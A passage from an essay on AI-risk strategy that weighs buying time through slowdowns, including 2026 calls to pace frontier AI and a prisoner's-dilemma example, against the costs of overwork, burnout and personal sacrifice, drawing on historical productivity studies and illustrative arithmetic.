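The comparison with a court also holds only if the two sides are roughly equal in strength. Schmied thought that most of the worries on his list get too little discussion. If he is right, the AI safety field has plenty of people arguing for action and few paid to argue against it. A funder could pay someone to make the best case against each large grant, which would delay less work than asking everyone to slow down.

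The same reader objected that doing less is not neutral. If people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they cause, someone who steps back has still made a choice, and the result might be worse than if they had carried on. This is correct. Under the formula, stopping altogether at 55% loses 0.10. Schmied said that he didn't endorse doing nothing, and that distorted judgement was only one of many considerations, though it happened to favour doing less.

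Another reader liked the argument but not the advice, because reflecting on your direction can itself be a way of trying hard. This reader suggested that the real danger is charging in a direction you fixed beforehand. That seems a better description, and it makes the advice easier to follow. A researcher can work a full week and spend Friday afternoons arguing against the project, although Schmied would answer that people who badly want a project to succeed won't argue against it very well. He would admire anyone who admitted to working too hard to think clearly and told others to trust them less.

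### Gaining time instead

All the advice so far takes the deadline as fixed, but people can also try to postpone it. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (November 2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that about half of alignment researchers should work on this, up from the roughly 20% they thought already were. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years and thought alignment would be hard.

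Their main reason was that a delay helps everybody. Suppose 300 people do alignment research and AI is five years away. Someone who does research until then contributes five person-years. Someone who delays AI by six days contributes about as much, because all 300 researchers get six more days to work. The delay also gives more time to the best researchers, who Larsen and colleagues thought might be over 50 to 100 times as valuable as the typical one. A typical researcher might therefore do more good by gaining time for the best ones than by competing with them.

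They also valued time gained at the end, just before someone builds dangerous AI, more than time gained now. By then the field will be larger, will know what the systems look like and will have AI assistants. A year of research with those assistants might be worth 5 to 10 years of research in 2022.

Linch, a reader who felt torn about the argument, pointed out that about 30,000 people were trying to make AI more capable, while about 300 were working on alignment. If one person can offset the work of only one of the 30,000, five years of effort delays AI by 5/30,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. That gives the 300 alignment researchers a total of 0.05 extra person-years, a hundredth of what the person would have contributed by doing research. So gaining time makes sense only for people who can affect the pace far more than an average AI developer does. Larsen and colleagues had such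 people in mind, and wanted tests whose results would make companies hold back a dangerous model, papers that would convince machine-learning researchers of the danger, and meetings where rival companies could learn to trust each other.

They answered eight objections. Larsen thought the strongest was that the most cautious companies would slow down and a less cautious one would build AGI first. They guessed that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of the careless ones, and they were willing to accept some of this risk to improve the chance that somebody would solve alignment in time.

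Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was considering this kind of work himself, but thought the world would be much worse off if large numbers of people followed the advice. He argued that telling people how powerful AGI will be often makes them want to help build it. Talented people had joined the leading companies to gain influence, and he thought the main effect had been to speed up AGI development. He also feared that a community organised around persuading others would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, and would soon stop thinking clearly.

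Someone then asked him why they couldn't sacrifice a little honesty to win political power while the world was at stake, and go back to normal once they had solved the problem. This is assumption 5 applied to integrity, and a good example of what Schmied would describe four years later. Habryka answered that people who have become slightly less sane also care slightly less about their sanity, so each compromise makes the next one easier. Others notice the bad reasoning and trust them less. He added that his friends would still have to solve alignment afterwards, which requires thinking clearly.

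### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, some of the people Larsen and colleagues had wanted to persuade asked for a way to slow AI. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

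The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. It is unclear how much the earlier persuasion contributed to the change of mood. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the change to a series of alarming disclosures by the companies, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

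Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), saying that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if used for alignment. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Larsen and colleagues had valued time near the end for much the same reason. Critics can reply that a company that always thinks it is too early to pause will never do so, but Amodei did say that the time to slow down had come.

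He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed to match it.

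### Why developers hurry each other

The other two steps need agreement because of a problem that Axios calls a classic prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but a company that slows down alone may lose. In an example with invented numbers, two developers can each be careful or fast. Getting to advanced AI first without a disaster is worth 1 to a developer, and anything else is worth 0. If only one developer is fast, it has a 90% chance of being first. Otherwise the chances are equal.

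| Choices | Years until advanced AI | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A fast, B careful | 4 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Both fast | 3 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A does better by being fast whether B is careful (0.72 against 0.45) or fast (0.35 against 0.08). B reasons the same way, so both are fast, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful.

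This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or greedy. Each only has to believe that time is short because the other is moving fast, and each makes the other's belief true. If both developers had been careful, a safety researcher with a five-year project would have finished a year before the deadline. Now the researcher will finish two years after it. Safety researchers can usually hurry without changing the deadline, but a developer who hurries brings it closer for everyone.

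In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, which he thinks is not worth it if the practices they copy are far from good enough.

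Karnofsky rejects the whole comparison. He told 80,000 Hours that many people in the industry don't wish they could slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly. In the example, a developer who thinks there is no chance of disaster values "both careful" and "both fast" equally, at 0.5, and will prefer the second if it wants the money sooner. It has no reason to sign an agreement to slow down, so someone would have to force it.

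Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded it, and his view excuses the company's place in the race. Support for the July letter also suggests that more people in the industry want to slow down than he allowed for a year earlier, although signing a letter is much easier than slowing down. The governments fit his description better. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake and backed limits on the chips it can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

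The measures companies have offered so far would gain much less than a year. In November Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects. If the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer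 than America's lead over China and would therefore require an agreement between the two countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day offer to slowing down to 85. Two weeks is still worth something by the arithmetic of 2022, since for 300 researchers it comes to more than 11 person-years. But a company that waits alone, however long it waits, gives its rivals that much time to catch up or pull ahead.

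## What overwork and personal sacrifice buy and cost

Most people who worry about AI can't move the deadline, but they can decide how much of their health, money and time to give up before it. Assumption 5 is a reason to give up a lot, because the losses would be small compared with the stakes or would come after the deadline. When the losses come depends on the sacrifice.

### Borrowing from the future

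Anna Salamon wrote *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) after various people told her that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She first considered how long the emergency would last. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals, sleep or exercise, running up credit-card debt or calling in favours from friends, but this leaves them worse off later, so it makes sense only if the emergency ends before then. Someone with five hours to fix something may be right to stay up all night, but someone with a year should go to bed, because they would be tired the next day and still have 364 days to go.

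Salamon also argued that the case for sacrifice depends on how well people know what would help. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows what they need, and might sensibly work overly long hours in a mind-numbing job to get it. But someone facing a problem that nobody understands can't tell which of their abilities will matter. They should keep general capacities such as health, curiosity, friendships and a range of skills, because these are more likely to help than whatever they could get by giving them up. She thought this was true even when time is short.

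She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period for AI was a couple of years away, or more than thirty, and she was pessimistic about how well people knew which approaches would help. She suspected that most people who were burning themselves out on a particular approach would do at least as much good, even over five years, by building general capacities. Some were exhausting themselves in machine-learning internships because they felt that AI risk required it. She had no objection to the obvious alignment experiments, or to people pushing their limits on work that excited them.

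Her advice rests mainly on the poor map, so a shorter forecast doesn't overturn it, though a better map might. But AI systems that do research, like those of Chen and colleagues, can already work cheaply on the best-mapped problems, so a person's late nights add least there. The questions that still need people are mostly the ones without a good map.

Salamon distinguished this kind of borrowing from a wake-up call. She had heard that people who come close to death sometimes drop habits and obligations they never really chose, and she thought AI risk might do the same for some. They might attempt research that could yield something new instead of research that feels predictable, or spend time with friends now in case there is no later. Borrowing and wake-up calls can both bring sudden, large changes, so she suggested telling them apart by what happens to the person's long-term abilities.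 After a wake-up call, people tend to look after their homes, exercise and study, while people who are running themselves down live on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in and say they have no time for exercise or textbooks.

In a comment, Salamon posted a passage she had cut about how claims of emergency spread. People pass on a message partly because it sounds urgent, so urgent messages spread widely whether or not they are true. She advised treating anyone who says "this is an emergency, so you must do X" a little like someone asking for money. A claim can spread easily and still be true, so she didn't think her argument settled whether any particular emergency was real.

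Some readers doubted that ordinary life builds the capacities Salamon wanted to protect. Ben Pace replied that much of it does little more than make people happy for the moment or raise their standing with friends. Another reader asked how an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more about AI risk than an hour spent thinking about AI risk, and complained that Salamon hadn't seemed very interested in explaining. The complaint is fair, because her argument supports rest, since tired people notice less, but gives much weaker support to any particular hobby.

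### Sixty hours a week or thirty-five

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, loved the essay but thought it pushed readers in one direction. Salamon had encouraged people to pursue their long-term goals, including love and children. Bensinger pointed out that preventing a catastrophe is one way to pursue those goals. He thought a parent who wants a child to go to college should save money and also look for ways to stop AI from killing the child first. He disliked writing that treats AI and daily life as separate. He also thought many people need nearly the opposite advice, that they ask too little of themselves, are less fragile than they fear, and can do harder things without first sorting out every personal problem. Salamon agreed that many people underrate themselves, and thought they were often the same people who burn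 out.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, defended some burnout, though he said he was very unsure. He thought a reasonable number of people would be good enough to hire if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. For them, the best plan might be to try 60 hours, even if some burned out and left alignment work for good. This is especially plausible if many more people will want to do the work later. Cotton-Barratt valued early work for the same reason, which applies to whole careers because the years lost to burnout are the later ones, when other people can step in.

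Salamon said she would agree if everything depended on one engineering project and the person would matter for only a year or two, but in 2022 she believed neither. Somebody who keeps learning may gain enough productivity in two years to make up for the field's growth. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she thought she still wasn't negligible.

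She also pointed out that someone just above the hiring bar adds little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the applicant would produce 105 units of work a year at 60 hours a week and the next candidate would produce 100. Hiring the applicant then adds only 5 units. The applicant should compare those 5 units, and the risk of burnout, with what they could do elsewhere in 35 hours a week. Finally, she thought that when people discuss each other as labour, they become afraid to share doubts, and a field that doesn't know what will work needs people who notice mistakes.

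By late 2026, one of her two conditions may hold, since a new recruit has only a year or two to make a difference if the shortest forecasts are right. The other condition is still unmet, because there is no single project on which everything depends.

### What long hours produce

Shlegeris's argument holds only if a person who works 60 hours a week gets much more done than one who works 35. The best-known evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records that investigators had collected for a government committee on workers' health. Most of the data are from 1916 and cover four groups of workers in a large factory in the Midlands: about 100 women turning fuze parts, and smaller groups of women, men and teenage boys. The 122 weekly observations have average hours ranging from 24 to 72.5. The factory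 paid most workers by the piece, so it kept good counts of their output.

Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and past about 63 hours total output fell. The table shows output on Pencavel's fitted curve, with the output of a 49-hour week set at 100.

| Hours a week | Output |
|---|---|
| 35 | 71 |
| 40 | 82 |
| 49 | 100 |
| 56 | 111 |
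| 63 | 114 |
| 70 | 111 |

A worker who went from 56 hours to 70 gave up 14 hours of rest and produced no more. But the same curve supports Shlegeris's assumption, since a worker at 60 hours produced about 1.6 times as much as at 35. Going from 40 hours to 56 raised output by 36%, so most of those extra hours were useful too. Extra hours achieved little only when the week was already long. Someone already working 49 hours could raise their output by at most 14%, however much overtime they worked.

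For the same number of hours, a week that included Sunday work yielded about 10% less output than a week with a day of rest. When this penalty and the curve relating output to hours come from the same regression, 70 hours over seven days yield roughly a tenth more than 48 hours over six, a small gain for 46% more hours. Pencavel calculated that the 48-hour week yielded slightly more, but he appears to have taken the curve and the penalty from different regressions.

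Pencavel conceded that his data might look almost anecdotal beside modern studies. The workers were also doing repetitive physical work during a war, when they might have pushed through fatigue that would slow them in peacetime. In a second set of records, for 43 women who cut the ends off shell forgings, output rose in proportion to hours up to 63 a week. On the other hand, the counts left out workers who fell ill from long hours, so the real harm may have been greater. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel compared adjacent weeks and argued that people who don't have time to recover from a long week do worse afterwards. A curve fitted to single weeks would miss some of that effect.

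Long hours may help more in research than in shell-making, because it takes time to get a hard problem back into one's head, so long stretches of work may be more productive per hour than short ones. Researchers can often get those stretches by cancelling meetings, though, without working more hours. Fatigue may also do more harm in research than a spoiled shell does, because a tired researcher may publish an error that misleads everyone who uses the result.

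In *Working Hours and Productivity* (2017), Collewet and Sauermann studied 332 call-centre agents in the Netherlands over about a year and a half. Managers set schedules centrally to match the expected number of calls, so an agent's hours had little to do with how energetic they felt. When an agent worked 1% longer, they answered about 0.9% more calls. Call quality rose slightly with longer hours, which partly offset the drop in calls per hour. At that rate, a 40% longer week would produce about 35% more calls, which is close to the increase in output when munition workers went from 40 hours to 56. Most of the agents worked part-time, though, and Collewet and Sauermann expected fatigue to be much stronger in full-time work.

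The evidence closest to research work comes from a Japanese firm of architects and design consultants. When the 2008–2009 recession reduced the firm's work, it cut overtime rather than staff. Shangguan and colleagues found that the teams' income per hour worked then rose by 7.6%, according to a 2021 column on the website of the Japanese economic research institute RIETI. They also found that long hours by a team's key members lowered the whole team's productivity and led to more design defects, the kind of harm that matters most in safety research.

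Rest doesn't explain all of the gain, because teams also shrank as the weaker members, who had joined only when the best ones couldn't handle the load, dropped out. Total output can also fall when hourly productivity rises. A team that works 20% fewer hours and is 7.6% more productive per hour completes 14% less work.

### A year's sprint against a steady pace

These studies mostly compare one day or week with another, but the burnout argument is about the effects of months of overwork. Suppose a researcher sprints for a year and gets 20% more done than usual, then produces half her usual output for six months while she recovers. The numbers are illustrative, though the munition workers' output did rise by about 20% when they went from 45 hours a week to 55. The table measures her output in months of work at her normal pace.

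| Months since the start | Sprint | Steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 12 | 14.4 | 12 |
| 15 | 15.9 | 15 |
| 18 | 17.4 | 18 |
| 24 | 23.4 | 24 |

She is 2.4 months ahead at the end of the year. She then loses half a month of that lead every month, so the steady worker overtakes her during month 17, and from month 18 she stays 0.6 months behind. The sprint therefore beats the steady pace only if the deadline comes before about month 17.

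She doesn't know when the deadline will come. Let p be the chance that it falls within the year, and suppose it is equally likely to fall at any point in that year. Her lead at the deadline is then 1.2 months on average. Leaving aside deadlines in months 12 to 18, the sprint pays on average if

1.2 × p > 0.6 × (1 − p)

which means if p is above one third. If work counts for twice as much in early worlds, the left side doubles and the threshold falls to one fifth. Including the months left out would favour the sprint a little, since her average lead during them is 0.9 months.

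The threshold depends even more on how she recovers. In the table, k is again the leverage of early effort. The last row assumes a 90% chance that she returns to normal straight after the sprint and a 10% chance that she leaves the field for good, losing nine years of work over a ten-year horizon.

| What follows the sprint | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half output for 6 months | 33% | 20% | 14% | 5% |
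| Half output for 12 months | 75% | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| 10% chance of leaving for good | 88% | 78% | 70% | 41% |

If she can count on recovering in six months and k is 10, she should sprint even at a 5% chance of a deadline within the year. That is a stronger case for overwork than Salamon allowed. But a 10% chance of leaving the field raises the threshold to 41%, and hardly anyone knows their chance of burning out to within ten percentage points. Under the shortest forecasts of November 2026, the chance of a deadline in the coming year is high enough to meet most of the thresholds in the table's first row and some of the others. Under Ord's forecast, it probably doesn't meet any of them.

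The deadline is the last day her work can still take effect. The calculation also gives every month of work equal value. If the months just before AI arrives matter most, as Cotra expects, and AI arrives in month 15, the sprinter will have done more work in total but will be working at half strength during those months. Under these assumptions, she also can't sprint every year, because she needs six months to recover from each sprint.

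In 2018 the LessWrong writer Raemon argued against this kind of pace in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*. He had once told himself that the world was burning, and became increasingly miserable over three years. He thought AI might arrive in ten or twenty years, which he called a marathon, though he accepted that he might eventually need to race for the finish. By the arithmetic above, a year of sprinting in 2018 would have put him slightly behind by 2020.

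### What can be undone

People make very different sacrifices for AI safety, and those they can reverse are a much smaller gamble on when advanced AI will arrive than those they can't.

| Sacrifice | When the cost falls | How far it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep and exercise | Within days or months | Mostly, unless it ends in burnout |
| Savings | When income stops, or in retirement | By earning the money again, over years |
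| A degree | When applying for jobs that require it | Often, if the university will take the student back |
| Shares in an AI company | When other holders sell theirs | Rarely |
| Having children | From the late thirties onwards | Often not at all |

Burnout can continue after the tiredness has passed. Several people told Salamon that after they began to worry about AI, they could no longer enjoy a serious hobby or an afternoon on the beach with friends, even on days they had set aside for it. One reader suspected that some people would have neglected themselves whatever they worked on, and Salamon granted that the causes needed a closer look.

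Raemon's post reports advice from Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk. Critch told people with enough savings to live comfortably for three years to quit their jobs and study AI full-time until they knew what to do. He said the studying should take between six months and two years, and the remaining savings would let people think clearly without worrying about rent. He meant the advice only for people who can direct their own studies and aren't already doing something equally important.

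Critch mainly argued that investing in one's ability to think and act matters more than donating one's last spare dollar. He was happy to spend money to save time, for example on food deliveries, taxis he could write in, an assistant or a personal trainer. This spending also sacrifices savings, but it protects the abilities that overwork uses up.

Building the reserve first takes a long time. Someone who saves 30% of their take-home pay and lives on the other 70% needs seven years to save three years of living costs, ignoring interest, and 14 months to save six months of living costs. Seven years is too long for someone who expects AI in three, so the smaller reserve makes more sense for them. Borrowing is the worst way to bet on an early date. At an illustrative interest rate of 20%, a credit-card debt doubles in about four years, so a person who was wrong about the date could owe twice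 as much by the time they find out.

The trade-off in leaving a degree depends on how much of it is left. A student in the final year gives up the degree to gain one year, whereas a first-year student gains three or more. A student who takes a year's leave and then returns loses one year but still gets the degree if AI comes late.

Salamon has described the sacrifice that harmed her most. Around 2016 she badly wanted a child, but thought she probably shouldn't have one because she expected short timelines and was able to contribute. She examined her feelings with every technique she knew, consulted people who might understand the psychology, and decided to hope for a child after advanced AI arrived. A few years later her friends mostly thought the decision had worked, but in her view it hadn't. She slid into what she called a "bleached out depression", in which she found it hard to care about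 anything and easier to go through the motions of trying.

This is one person's account, and she says that even she found the effect hard to see. But it describes a kind of loss that Kyriacos's thread left out, and she had given something up for an early date that didn't come. Bensinger found it persuasive and wondered whether he or people he knew were making the same mistake, although he didn't feel that he was giving anything up by not having children. Salamon warned people, especially those near the end of their fertile years, against plans for their deepest goals that they accept in words but don't really believe, which is narrower advice than "don't wait".

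Suppose someone plans to delay having children until after advanced AI arrives. They have about five fertile years left, and they think AI has a 50% chance of arriving in that time and a 70% chance of going well if it does. Their plan then has a 35% chance of working as intended, unless later medicine lets them have children after those years.

### Giving something up in order to speak

Some people make sacrifices for reasons other than getting more work done. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, before he wrote his best-known forecasts. OpenAI required departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take the shares back.

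Kokotajlo made this sacrifice to be free to say what he thought of his former employer, not to gain extra hours of work, so none of the curves in this section apply to it. That freedom is useful whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. The sacrifice did not harm his health or judgement, and it may have improved his judgement, since someone who holds a fortune in an AI company's shares, or has promised not to criticise it, has a reason to think well of the company.

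A sacrifice made to gain working time should be as small as possible, but a sacrifice made as a protest, such as a resignation, persuades people partly because the person gives up a lot. The most painful sacrifice isn't necessarily the most useful, though it is tempting to assume so. One of Salamon's readers retold a story, possibly a fable, about an environmentalist who asked a rally whether they would go to jail for the cause. The crowd cheered, and cheered again when he asked whether they would die for it. When he asked whether they would cut their hair and put on a suit, they fell silent.

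Savings make it easier to refuse an employer. An engineer who has donated everything may have to help with a dangerous release, when six months of saved living costs would have let them resign.
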